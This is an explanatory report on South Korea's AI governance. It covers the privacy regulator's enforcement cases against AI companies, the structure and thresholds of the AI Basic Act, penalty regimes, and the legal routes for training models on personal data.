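# South Korea's AI rules: from data protection to the AI Basic Act

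## Korea's regulators, laws and place in AI

South Korea regulates artificial intelligence mainly through two statutes. The Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), the country's general data-protection law, has applied since 2011 to organisations that handle personal data, including those that train AI models on it. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, supports the domestic industry with research funding, training data and data centres, and places duties on businesses that offer AI products and services. The European Union passed a similarly broad law in 2024, and Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, considers Korea's the first comprehensive AI law of a single country.

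The newer law, Act No. 20676, is called both the "Framework Act" and the "Basic Act" in English. The Korean title literally reads "basic act", but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, follows Korean translation guidelines and uses "framework act" in its translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The law's text keeps changing, so a statement about it needs a date. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists two amending acts up to 20 January 2026, and 이 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that a government study group began drafting the wording of further changes in September 2026.

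Four public bodies do most of the work:

- The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) is the privacy regulator that enforces PIPA. It also publishes its reading of that law for AI companies, for example in the guidelines on generative AI of August 2025 that White & Case's *AI Watch* lists.
- The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) both promotes the AI industry and enforces the AI Basic Act. It describes its approach as "minimum regulation", according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, and for at least the first year it is holding back fines except in cases of serious harm.
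- The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, sets national AI policy and coordinates the ministries. Until 2025 its name was the National AI Committee, and the official English translation of the Act has a third name for it, the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy.
- The AI Safety Institute researches and tests the safety of AI systems for the state. It opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the Act that now provides for it.

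### The layers of Korean law

Korean legal rules are ranked, and no rule may contradict one above it. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Korean Legislation System* puts the Constitution first, followed by acts of the National Assembly, presidential decrees, ordinances of the prime minister and the ministries, and finally the administrative rules that agencies write. The Constitutional Court decides whether an act violates the Constitution. The Supreme Court makes the final ruling on decrees and the rules below them, according to the Ministry of Government Legislation.

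South Korea sets most of its AI rules at four levels: act, enforcement decree, ministry notice and guideline. The duty to keep very large models safe appears at all four.

The state may restrict people's rights only through an act passed by the National Assembly, so any duty on a business must be based on one. For very large models, Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires businesses to identify, assess and reduce the risks of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The article does not specify the amount.

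The enforcement decree fills in such gaps. It is a presidential decree, as binding as the act behind it, but the government can change it without returning to the National Assembly. The cabinet adopted the AI Basic Act's decree on 21 January 2026, one day before both took effect, and it supplies the missing number (10^26 operations). Article 3 of the Act also promises a voice in policy to people who have difficulty using AI, and the decree defines who they are. A draft amendment of May 2026 added jobseekers, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the capital region, among others, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's newsletter *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

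A notice (*gosi*) is a rule that a single ministry issues, usually on technical matters. Notices are administrative rules, which rank lowest. Lee Wankyu, then minister of government legislation, wrote in Asia Economy's *[Public Voices] The Importance of Administrative Rules for Substantive Rule of Law* that Korea has about 19,000 administrative rules, and that acts delegate to some of them matters that directly affect citizens' rights and duties. The warnings on hand sanitiser bottles, for example, come from an administrative rule. MSIT has drafted a notice on how companies should carry out the safety duty in Article 32. It was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA (2026), an association of software companies, asked the ministry to hold it back until work on revising the Act had finished. The interior ministry has moved faster with a comparable rule under a separate act on AI in the public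 sector. By November 2026 it had put into force a regulation on how public bodies list and publish the AI services they use, as 강 (2026) reported in *행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도…AI 서비스 관리·공개기준 마련*.

Guidelines explain how a ministry interprets the law, but they are not binding in themselves. MSIT has published five under the AI Basic Act, listed in Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026). They cover transparency, safety, how to decide whether a system is high-impact AI (AI in a listed area that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights), the duties that follow if it is, and impact assessment. Ignoring them is still risky for a company, because the ministry that wrote them also investigates and fines. The national AI ethics principles, which government ministries issued jointly on 21 August as *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (관계부처 합동, 2026), are softer still. They set out common values for people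 who develop and use AI.

Korea's current National Assembly received 477 bills that mention AI in its first 29 months or so, up to 19 October 2026, against 170 in the whole previous four-year term (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee responded with a framework under which ministries should first try to amend the AI Basic Act, another existing act or lower-level rules, and propose a new act only where those are not enough. Defence and national security are the main exception, because the AI Basic Act does not apply to them. Data centres, where industry needs a law quickly, may be another.

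### Models, computation and chips

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on a very broad body of text, images or other data, and that the developer or other companies then adapt to many tasks. Many Korean AI services use another company's foundation model. Shin & Kim give the example of Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service. Training is the long and expensive process that produces the model. Inference is running the finished model each time a user makes a request.

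Legislators who want to single out the most powerful models commonly use training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, because they need a measure that works before anyone knows what the model can do. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading data-centre chip from 2022, would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26. Ten thousand such chips running continuously at full speed would take about 116 days.

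The 10^26 in the Korean decree is a total of this kind. FLOPS also stands for floating-point operations per second, a measure of how fast a machine is, and even careful writers mix up the two senses. Both Lee and White & Case describe the Korean threshold as a per-second rate. No system would meet it on that reading, since the fastest supercomputers manage around 10^18 operations per second, a hundred million times too few. The International Trade Administration correctly treats the figure as training compute. White & Case also attach the number to high-impact AI, but it belongs to a different legal class, high-performance AI, which covers frontier models. High-impact status depends on what a system is for, whatever its size, and a system can fall into both classes.

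Three kinds of chip matter for Korean policy. One is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which originally drew images on screens. It does thousands of simple calculations at once, as training a neural network requires, and developers train most large models on GPUs from the American company Nvidia.

An AI model consists of billions of numbers that the processor must repeatedly fetch from memory, and a fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait. Manufacturers stack several memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, with a very wide connection that carries far more data per second than ordinary memory can. Advanced AI chips use several such stacks, so a shortage of HBM limits how many of these chips companies can build.

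A neural processing unit (NPU) is a chip designed almost entirely for neural network arithmetic. It is less flexible than a GPU but costs less and uses less power. In Korean policy documents the term usually means chips from domestic designers such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which focus mainly on inference. The government wants to create demand for these chips. One of the seven task forces that the National AI Strategy Committee set up in November 2026 must test at least ten pairings of Korean models with Korean NPUs, build three AI services, and deploy them at five or more public or industrial sites.

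### A middle power in AI

A middle power in AI is a country that has real influence on AI markets and rule-making but hosts none of the companies that train the most capable current models. Korea meets both conditions.

South Korea is important in AI first of all because of its memory chips. Two Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so the American companies that design and buy AI chips depend on Korean factories. Korea also has its own model makers. The law firm Shin & Kim lists Naver, the country's largest search company, alongside OpenAI as a typical AI developer under the Act because of its HyperCLOVA models. Most countries have no comparable company. Korean rules also apply to foreign companies. An AI company with no office in Korea must appoint a representative there if, for example, its services average a million Korean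 users a day.

Korea has no developer that competes with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for the strongest model, and no GPU that competes with Nvidia's. The government does not treat this as permanent. The strategy committee's action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. In September 2026, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, argued that slowing down is a different matter for a country that is still catching up than for one in the lead. He wanted effective safeguards against the risks but no slowdown in research or industrial use, as 박 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*. His argument is weakened by the fact that every country except the leader can make it, but it does explain why the Korean government can back safety duties for frontier models while rejecting a slowdown.

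### Chronology, 2011 to November 2026

- **30 September 2011:** PIPA takes effect.
- **5 August 2020:** An overhaul of PIPA turns the PIPC into a central government agency with its own enforcement powers.
- **26 December 2024:** The National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announces; promulgation follows on 21 January 2025.
- **8 September 2025:** The National AI Strategy Committee holds its launch, and MSIT publishes the first draft of the enforcement decree.
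- **22 January 2026:** The AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree take effect, and the grace period on fines begins.
- **21 July 2026:** The remaining parts of an amendment from January take effect, among them priority for AI products in public purchasing, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).
- **20 August 2026:** The National Assembly adds the AI special provision to PIPA, which opens lawfully collected personal data to AI development, as 이 (2026), in *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다…개보법 개정안 국회 통과*, reports.
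- **13 October 2026:** The cabinet approves an AI Basic Act amendment on sharing training data, due in force in April 2027, as 김 (2026), in *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과*, reports.
- **6 November 2026:** The National AI Strategy Committee adopts its framework for AI legislation.

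## How the privacy regulator came to police AI

The PIPC sanctioned an AI company for the first time in April 2021, almost five years before the AI Basic Act took effect. Its mandate covered personal data, not AI, but companies building chatbots and scoring models in Korea used a great deal of personal data. PIPA applies regardless of technology, so a chatbot maker has the same basic obligations as a hospital or a bank.

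### What PIPA requires

PIPA defines personal data as information about a living person that identifies them, either alone or when easily combined with other information. Data in which a company has replaced names with codes still counts, though lighter rules apply to it. Anonymous data does not count.

An organisation needs a lawful basis before it collects personal data. Korean companies have mostly relied on consent, which requires them to explain first what they will collect, why and for how long, and to leave the person free to refuse. Article 15 also allows other grounds, including a duty under another law, a contract with the person, and a legitimate interest of the company that clearly outweighs the person's rights. A parent or guardian must consent for a child under 14, and a company that sends data abroad needs a separate ground for doing so, often a separate consent.

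Purpose limitation has given AI developers the most trouble. A company may use personal data for the purpose it stated at collection or for something reasonably related to it, but it has to ask again for most other uses. Someone who gives an app their messages to get dating advice has not agreed to let the company train a chatbot on them. The AI special provision will loosen this rule for AI development from 9 March 2027, according to *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (박, 2026).

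Organisations must also protect the data they hold, for example with encryption, access controls and access logs. After a leak, they currently have 72 hours to tell the people affected and, above certain thresholds, the PIPC. People can ask to see the data an organisation holds about them and demand that it correct, delete or stop processing that data.

### From committee to enforcement agency

For PIPA's first nine years, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety supervised most organisations and the Korea Communications Commission supervised online services, while the PIPC was a committee that deliberated and gave opinions. The overhaul of August 2020 moved these functions into the PIPC and made it a central administrative agency, according to The Asia Business Daily's *1st Anniversary Press Conference of the Personal Information Protection Commission* (2021).

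The PIPC's independence is limited. It belongs to the executive and sits under the prime minister, and the president appoints its nine commissioners, five of them on the recommendation of parties in the National Assembly. But the prime minister may not direct its investigations or sanctions, which sets it apart from a ministry. The change also mattered abroad, because the EU looks for an independent supervisor in a country before it lets companies send Europeans' data there without extra safeguards. The European Commission approved such transfers to Korea in December 2021.

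The PIPC can demand documents, inspect premises and open an investigation on its own initiative. If it finds a violation, Article 64 of PIPA lets it order the organisation to stop the violation, suspend processing, or take any other measure necessary to protect personal data. That last power later proved important for AI models.

It can also impose two kinds of financial sanction, which English-language reports tend to call "fines". A penalty (*gwajinggeum*) can rise with the company's revenue. An administrative fine (*gwataeryo*) is for lesser, often procedural failings and is tens of millions of won at most. In July 2026, KT, a telecoms company that had suffered data breaches, received nearly the full range of sanctions: a penalty of 53.979 billion won, a correction order, a recommendation, an order to publish the sanctions and an accusation of obstruction (PIPC, 2026).

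### Lee Luda, 2021

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, released the chatbot Lee Luda ("Iruda") in December 2020. It had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. Users complained that it produced racist, homophobic and ableist language. Press coverage prompted the PIPC to investigate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*.

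The investigators looked at where Luda's sentences came from. Scatter Lab ran two other apps, Textat and Science of Love, which analyzed people's relationships using conversations they submitted from KakaoTalk, Korea's dominant messaging service. According to Lee (2021), in *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data*, the company had collected 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users and trained the chatbot on them. Luda also drew its replies from a store of these messages, so its users were often reading sentences that a real person had written to someone else. According to Verdict, the data covered 200,000 children under 14, and training material containing names ended up on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

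Scatter Lab argued that users had agreed because the terms they accepted at login mentioned the development of new services. The PIPC held that nobody could have foreseen Luda from those words, so the company had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it had collected them. It found eight violations, and on 28 April 2021 it imposed a penalty of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won and issued corrective orders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* (2021). The penalty and fines totalled about 93,000 US dollars.

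The public was angry about the chatbot's hate speech, but none of the eight violations concerned what it had said. The PIPC punished the handling of messages because that was the part of the affair PIPA covered. The decision established that training a model on personal data is a use of that data and, like any other use, needs a lawful basis. The PIPC did not have to decide whether it could make a company delete a model, because Scatter Lab had promised in January to destroy Luda's database and dialogue model. A month after the decision, the PIPC published a checklist on personal data for AI developers.

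### ChatGPT and the first inspections, 2023 to 2024

For about nine hours on 20 and 21 March 2023, Korean time, some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus could see other subscribers' names, email addresses, billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. The cause was a bug in open-source software that OpenAI used as a cache, a temporary store that speeds up a service. The people exposed included 687 Korean users, according to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* (2023).

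Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI compliance* records that OpenAI missed the 24-hour deadline that online services then had for reporting a leak. The PIPC fined the company 3.6 million won, less than 3,000 dollars, for missing it. The PIPC did not hold OpenAI liable for poor security, because ordinary precautions would hardly have caught the bug.

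The punishment was trivial, but it put the leading AI company under the PIPC's supervision, and the PIPC soon went further than leaks. It carried out preliminary inspections, a newer tool that lets it examine a service where it sees a high risk and recommend changes without first proving a violation. It inspected six large AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, over about five months, according to The Asia Business Daily. In March 2024 it asked the companies, among other things, to tell users clearly that human reviewers might read their conversations.

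### The score model that Alipay had to destroy, 2025

Kakao Pay is a payment service that people in Korea can use in Apple's App Store. Apple turned to Alipay Singapore, part of a Chinese payments group, for a "non-sufficient funds" (NSF) score, which estimates how likely a customer is to have enough money in the account to cover a purchase. Alipay needed data about Kakao Pay's customers to build the model that produces the score.

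PIPC (2025) reports that Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on all its users three times between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the model. The transfers contained 24 kinds of data, including scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of payments and transfers over the previous seven days. Kakao Pay then sent such data every day from 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024, eventually covering about 40 million people. Fewer than a fifth of its users had Apple devices, but it also sent the data of Android users, whose scores Apple had no use for.

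The case depended partly on the difference between entrusting data and providing them. A company that entrusts data to a contractor to process on its behalf mainly has to disclose the arrangement. If the recipient takes on responsibility for the processing, the company is providing data to a third party and needs a legal basis such as consent. The PIPC treated Kakao Pay as having provided data abroad without consent and imposed a penalty of 5.97 billion won. It also imposed a penalty of 2.4 billion won and an administrative fine of 2.2 million won on Apple, which had entrusted work to Alipay without disclosing this in its privacy policy.

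On 22 January 2025, the PIPC ordered Alipay to destroy the score model, on the ground that Alipay had built it from unlawfully provided data, but did not fine the company.

A trained model keeps working after the developer deletes the customer records used to train it, so an order covering only the records would have left Alipay with the benefit of the violation. The order requires Alipay to destroy the model itself. It does not forbid Alipay from building another model on lawfully obtained data.

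The PIPC's release gives no deadline and does not explain how Korean officials would check that a company in Singapore had erased every copy. A scoring model is also cheap to replace. The maker of a large language model may have mixed unlawful messages into trillions of words of other text, and the same order against it could destroy an investment of billions of dollars. The PIPC has not yet shown that it would issue such an order.

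Lee and Swift (2025), in *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case*, read the decision as a sign that privacy regulators now care about what companies build with data as well as how they handle it. IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, places Korea at the leading edge of global practice. That slightly overstates Korea's lead, since the US Federal Trade Commission had already made the photo app company Everalbum delete its face recognition models in 2021. The Korean order was unusual because it reached across a border.

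Kakao Pay challenged the sanctions, but the Seoul Administrative Court upheld them on 11 June 2026 (Sung 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The judges found that users had consented to identity checks and bill settlement, but not to the transfer of their data or the calculation of NSF scores. They also noted that some customers had never used Apple's services. The court's reasoning is close to the PIPC's in the Luda case.

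### DeepSeek, 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a chatbot that rivalled American ones. In February, on the PIPC's advice, it suspended new downloads in Korea while the PIPC inspected the service. People who already had the app could keep using it.

The inspection showed that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The most sensitive data were prompts, the text users type into the chatbot. DeepSeek passed them to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred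 South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The PIPC considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek blocked it on 10 April. The service also gave users no way to keep their prompts out of AI training and did not check their ages.

The PIPC did not fine DeepSeek but issued two kinds of recommendation. According to The Asia Business Daily, the PIPC issues a correction recommendation for a clear violation, and this has the effect of a corrective order if the company accepts it within ten days. It issues an improvement recommendation when a violation is less clear but the practice ought to change. For DeepSeek, the correction recommendations covered the overseas transfers and the deletion of prompts that Volcano already had. The improvement recommendations included finding and destroying any data on children and appointing a representative in Korea. DeepSeek had 60 days to report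 on both kinds.

On 28 April, five days after the decision, DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations, published a Korean-language privacy policy and resumed downloads, according to *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025). The suspension had probably been more effective than any penalty would have been. The app was free and DeepSeek had little Korean revenue on which to base a penalty, so the PIPC could put more pressure on the company by cutting off new users.

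The new policy did not settle everything. In September 2026 the PIPC found that DeepSeek was answering Korean users' privacy requests in Chinese.

### Siri and the follow-up checks of 2026

The main AI case of 2026 concerned Apple's use of Siri recordings and their transcripts to improve the voice assistant without proper consent. After October 2019, Apple asked for separate consent to use the recordings but kept using the transcripts without a separate legal basis, according to Financial News' *Targeted Ads Hidden Behind "Mandatory Consent" Lead to 10.558 Billion Won* (2026). The PIPC held that a person's words remain personal data after software has turned speech into text. In July 2026 it imposed 252 million won in penalties on an Apple affiliate, as MLex's *Apple affiliates sanctioned over Siri data practices, data transfers in South Korea* (2026) reports. Apple had made the use of transcripts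 opt-in during the investigation.

Much of the PIPC's other work on AI that year was more routine. In March, at a forum that 11 generative AI companies attended, it presented an assessment that found the privacy policies of generative AI services lacking, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026). In September it tested how companies that had done badly in the previous year's assessment handled privacy requests. *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신* (전, 2026) reports that Wrtn Technologies, the Korean writing service, did not answer at all. OpenAI had a representative in Korea, as the law requires, but the representative handled complaints poorly. The PIPC recommended that Wrtn, OpenAI, DeepSeek and two other companies improve their procedures.

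These failings are minor compared with the Alipay case, but a right to deletion is of little use to someone who cannot get a reply in a language they read.

### Decisions without a human: Article 37-2

Article 37-2, in force since 15 March 2024, is the one provision in PIPA that deals with AI by name. It covers decisions that an organisation makes by processing personal data in a fully automated system, including one that uses AI, and gives people two rights with different conditions.

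The right to refuse applies only if the decision significantly affects the person's rights or duties. It would cover the automatic rejection of a job application or termination of a delivery driver's contract, but not a film recommendation. It also does not apply if the organisation bases the decision on the person's consent, a legal requirement or a contract with the person. When somebody validly refuses, the organisation must either not apply the decision or have a human remake it, unless it has a legitimate reason not to.

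The right to an explanation is broader, because a person can ask for one after any fully automated decision, even if consent or a contract rules out refusal. Organisations must also publish the criteria and procedures they use for such decisions, so that people can check them beforehand.

Consent is one of the grounds that remove the right to refuse under Article 37-2, and a bank or an employer can ask for it on the application form. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) sums up the article as a right to consent and a right to know with regard to AI, but "right to consent" is too strong. The article also excludes automated decisions that public authorities make under the General Act on Public Administration. 양 worries about AI that selects welfare recipients or looks for benefit fraud, and Article 37-2 would not apply if an authority automated those decisions under that act.

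The word "fully" narrows the article further. Suppose an employer uses AI to score video interviews. If the system rejects everyone below a certain score and no one reviews the results, the decision is fully automated. If a hiring committee considers the scores along with the applications before deciding, the decision is not fully automated, and the applicant has neither right under the article, even if the committee agrees with the system every time. The PIPC interprets the article as requiring real human involvement, so a decision still counts as fully automated if a manager signs a list without reading it.

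It is hard to tell whether a person has really reviewed a decision or only signed it off. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on each file and can overrule the score is involved, at least on paper. Psychologists have long observed that people tend to defer to automated advice, especially under time pressure. An applicant cannot see how long the recruiter spent, and an employer can avoid Article 37-2 by adding a brief review that seldom changes the result. Lawmakers had a reason to limit the right, since a right to refuse every decision involving software would cover most of what a large organisation does. But the limit means that Article 37-2 protects people least when AI advises and a busy person approves, which is how many organisations prefer to use it.

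### Penalties before and after September 2026

The penalties in the early AI cases were low. Scatter Lab paid about 170 won for each person whose messages it had used, and Kakao Pay paid about 150 won for each user whose data it had sent abroad, both little more than ten US cents.

By then PIPA allowed much larger penalties. In September 2023 the cap rose from 3 percent of the revenue connected with the violation to 3 percent of the company's total revenue. The PIPC leaves out revenue that the company can show is unrelated to the violation. If the company has no revenue, or its revenue cannot be calculated, the cap is 2 billion won.

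After a huge data breach at Coupang, the country's largest online retailer, the PIPC imposed a penalty of 624.681 billion won in June 2026 for weak security and for collecting data without a legal basis. The maximum under the higher cap would have been 1.3637 trillion won, and the previous record, against the telecoms company SK Telecom, was 134.8 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *37.5 Million Data Leaked* (2026). Coupang's parent company is listed in the United States, and Fortune (2026) reports that the affair grew into a diplomatic dispute between the two countries. The highest fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won, about a twenty-thousandth of Coupang's penalty.

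The National Assembly has since raised the cap again. From 11 September 2026, the PIPC can impose fines of up to 10 percent of total revenue in grave or repeated cases, or up to 5 billion won where revenue can't be used as the basis. The main triggers are intent or gross negligence that harms at least ten million people, and a repeat of the same violation within three years of a penalty (최 2026, *개보위, 개인정보 152만 건 유출 한전에 '최대 과징금 20억원' 기준 검토*). For a company with Coupang's revenue, 10 percent would be about 4.5 trillion won. The new cap will seldom apply, though. The state electricity company KEPCO reported a leak affecting 1.52 million people in November 2026, and on the facts known so far, the ordinary cap applies.

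A less noticeable change, to how the PIPC calculates revenue, may matter more to AI companies. Until May 2026 it used a three-year average. It now uses that average or the previous year's revenue, whichever is higher, according to Shin & Kim. The old method favored fast-growing companies, because when sales double every year, the average is much lower than the latest figure.

The two largest penalties, against Coupang and SK Telecom, both followed leaks. In the AI cases, none has exceeded Kakao Pay's 5.97 billion won.

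### Where PIPA stops

In January 2026 the PIPC began a preliminary review of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after reports from abroad that people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the PIPC first had to establish whether it had jurisdiction. A recognisable face is personal data, but PIPA regulates organisations that process data as part of their work, and the person who asks for the image is usually a private individual. To apply PIPA to xAI, the PIPC would have to treat generating the image, or using the original photograph, as the company's own processing.

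The media regulator had a more direct route because it did not need to establish whose data anyone had processed. On 14 January the Media and Communications Commission, successor to the Korea Communications Commission, told X, the social network that offers Grok, to set up measures to protect young people from harmful content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Media and Communications Commission ordered X to establish safety measures*.

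Other harms involve no personal data. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice to someone who has told it nothing about themselves. A model can write malicious code, or insult an ethnic group without mentioning any individual. An AI imitation of a dead actor may distress the family, but PIPA protects only living people. Even if Scatter Lab had trained Luda only on messages whose authors had all agreed, Luda's remarks about minorities would have been just as offensive, and they would not have violated PIPA.

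PIPA does not cover the safety of models themselves either. The PIPC can ask where a developer got its data, who else received it, how well the developer guards it and whether users can object. But the law does not require anyone to test what a model can do or to keep it under control after release. Even the PIPC's order that Alipay destroy a model depended on the origin of the data, and the PIPC would have had no ground for that order if Kakao Pay's users had given valid consent.

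## When personal data may be used to train AI

Korean law currently gives a company four main ways to train a model on personal data. It can obtain consent, pseudonymise the data for research, claim a legitimate interest in data that are already public, or apply for a temporary exemption in a regulatory sandbox. From 9 March 2027, the AI special provision will also let a company reuse data it already holds for training if the PIPC approves.

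Suppose a robotaxi developer's test cars film the streets of Seoul, and the company wants to train its driving model on the footage, which shows faces and number plates. PIPA lets a company film in public from a moving vehicle if it makes the filming obvious and the people in view do not refuse. That makes the recording lawful, but the company still needs a legal basis for training a model on the unmasked video.

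### Consent

Any organisation can train any kind of model on personal data if it named training as a purpose when it obtained consent. Clients preparing AI services most often ask the law firm DLG whether they may train on what their users type in, according to *개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?* (방, 2026). Some want to improve an existing service's answers and others want to build a new service. Training to improve the same chatbot's answers may be close enough to the original purpose to need no new consent, but training to build a new product probably is not, as the Scatter Lab case showed.

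Consent is more complicated when one company holds the data and another trains the model. A shop might paste customer complaints into an outside AI service, or an employer might upload job applications. Cho Soo-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, argues that the AI provider is only a contractor if it just summarises the text or drafts replies. If it keeps the text to improve its own model, the shop may have provided personal data to a third party, which requires the customers' consent or another legal basis. Personal ChatGPT accounts allow training on conversations unless the user turns the setting off, as 최 (2026) notes in *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지*. The shop's customers don't hold the account, so they never see this setting. Cho advises companies to rule out such training in their contracts.

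The robotaxi developer could ask its passengers for consent in the app, but it has no practical way to ask pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, the people its model most needs to learn about.

### Pseudonymised information

Pseudonymising data means deleting or replacing details so that nobody can identify a person without additional information, such as a key that matches codes to names. Since August 2020, PIPA has allowed organisations to process pseudonymised information without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. Scientific research includes privately funded research and the development of technology, so a company can use pseudonymised data to build a commercial product. It can also share the data with others for the same purposes. It must store the additional information separately and may not try to re-identify anyone. If two organisations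 want to combine their datasets, a designated institution must combine them.

This works well for tables. A bank can replace customers' names with codes and lose almost nothing that a credit model needs. It works less well for video. The robotaxi developer can blur faces and number plates and still teach its model to recognise lanes and vehicles. But a driving model also has to learn from people's posture and the small movements of drivers and pedestrians, according to ZDNet Korea's *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"* (2026). A blurred face no longer shows whether a pedestrian at the kerb has seen the car. Blurring may not hide who the person is either, since a neighbour could recognise them by their clothes, walk and street.

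### Publicly available data

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the web, which contains the names, opinions and life stories of people who have never dealt with the developer. In July 2024 the PIPC published guidance on such data, in which it pointed developers to legitimate interest, one of the grounds in Article 15 of PIPA, and asked for safeguards such as filters that stop the model from repeating personal details.

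A court could still weigh a developer's interest against people's rights differently. Legitimate interest also does not cover sensitive data such as health records or political views, for which PIPA requires separate consent or a basis in another law. Both are common on the web, and a developer that copies billions of pages cannot reliably remove them. In a December 2025 study, the Korea Legislation Research Institute noted demand for clear legal grounds for developers to use personal data together with public data.

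The guidance does little to help the robotaxi developer, because people walking down a street have not published anything. The developer could use dashcam clips that drivers have posted online, although the pedestrians in them did not post them. It could also claim a legitimate interest in using its own footage, but it would have to show that this interest clearly outweighs the rights of many thousands of strangers. If the PIPC disagreed, the company would risk a penalty and perhaps an order to destroy the model, like the one Alipay received.

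### The regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox suspends specific rules for one company so that it can test a product under supervision. Companies have used it to work with unmasked voice and video, for example to detect phone scams or improve self-driving robots. An exemption normally lasts two years, and at most four.

The exemption covers only the rules and scope written into it, as the patent attorney 권 (2026) explains in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*. The company must tell users about the exemption and when it expires, and it remains liable for damage. The authorities can halt the test if the company breaks the conditions or endangers people. In May 2026, MSIT exempted an AI system that films severely injured patients in a hospital's trauma room. Many arrive unconscious, so the hospital may film them without prior consent, but it must ask for their consent afterwards and de-identify the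 footage.

On the same day, the government allowed the use of unmasked video to make delivery robots safer. Delivery robots have much the same problem with pedestrians as robotaxis, so an exemption like this is the best existing route for the robotaxi developer. But it lasts at most four years, and the developer will want to keep training on new footage for as long as it runs cars. A competitor with the same problem needs its own exemption. 권 raises a different difficulty, which is that the patients, pedestrians and callers in these tests never applied to take part.

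### The AI special provision

The special provision makes this kind of exemption a permanent part of PIPA. The National Assembly passed it on 20 August 2026, merging a bill by Min Byung-deok of the governing Democratic Party with one by Ko Dong-jin of the opposition People Power Party. The government promulgated it on 8 September as Act No. 21910, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행* (장, 2026).

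Under the new Article 28-12, an organisation may use personal data it has lawfully collected to develop AI, beyond the purpose for which it collected them. Improving an existing model counts as development. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, sets out the conditions, and the organisation has to meet all of them:

- Given the type of data and their role in the project, it would be difficult to develop the AI with anonymised or pseudonymised data.
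- The organisation processes the data in a secure environment, or adds safeguards that fit its circumstances, for example if it uses a cloud service.
- The purpose includes the public interest, the protection of the people in the data or of others, or a benefit to society.
- The risk of unfairly harming the people in the data or others is manifestly low.

The PIPC's English press release, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), joins two conditions, the difficulty of using masked data and the public interest, with "or", which makes the provision seem far broader than it is.

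The PIPC decides whether an application meets the conditions. ZDNet Korea reports that the PIPC will set up an expert committee and decide within 30 days, or within 15 if it has already seen a similar case. The PIPC can attach further conditions. Approval lifts other parts of PIPA only if the PIPC names the articles it is setting aside in each case, a requirement added by the National Assembly's legislation committee. The PIPC can set aside any of the limits on using data for new purposes, the duty to tell people where their data came from, and the rules on sensitive data, video and contractors abroad.

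If an application involves sensitive data, official identification numbers or other serious risks, the organisation must assess the risks beforehand and submit the results. The enforcement decree will define these cases. After approval, the organisation must state the purpose and type of use in its privacy policy. The PIPC must publish who applied, the main points it reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment.

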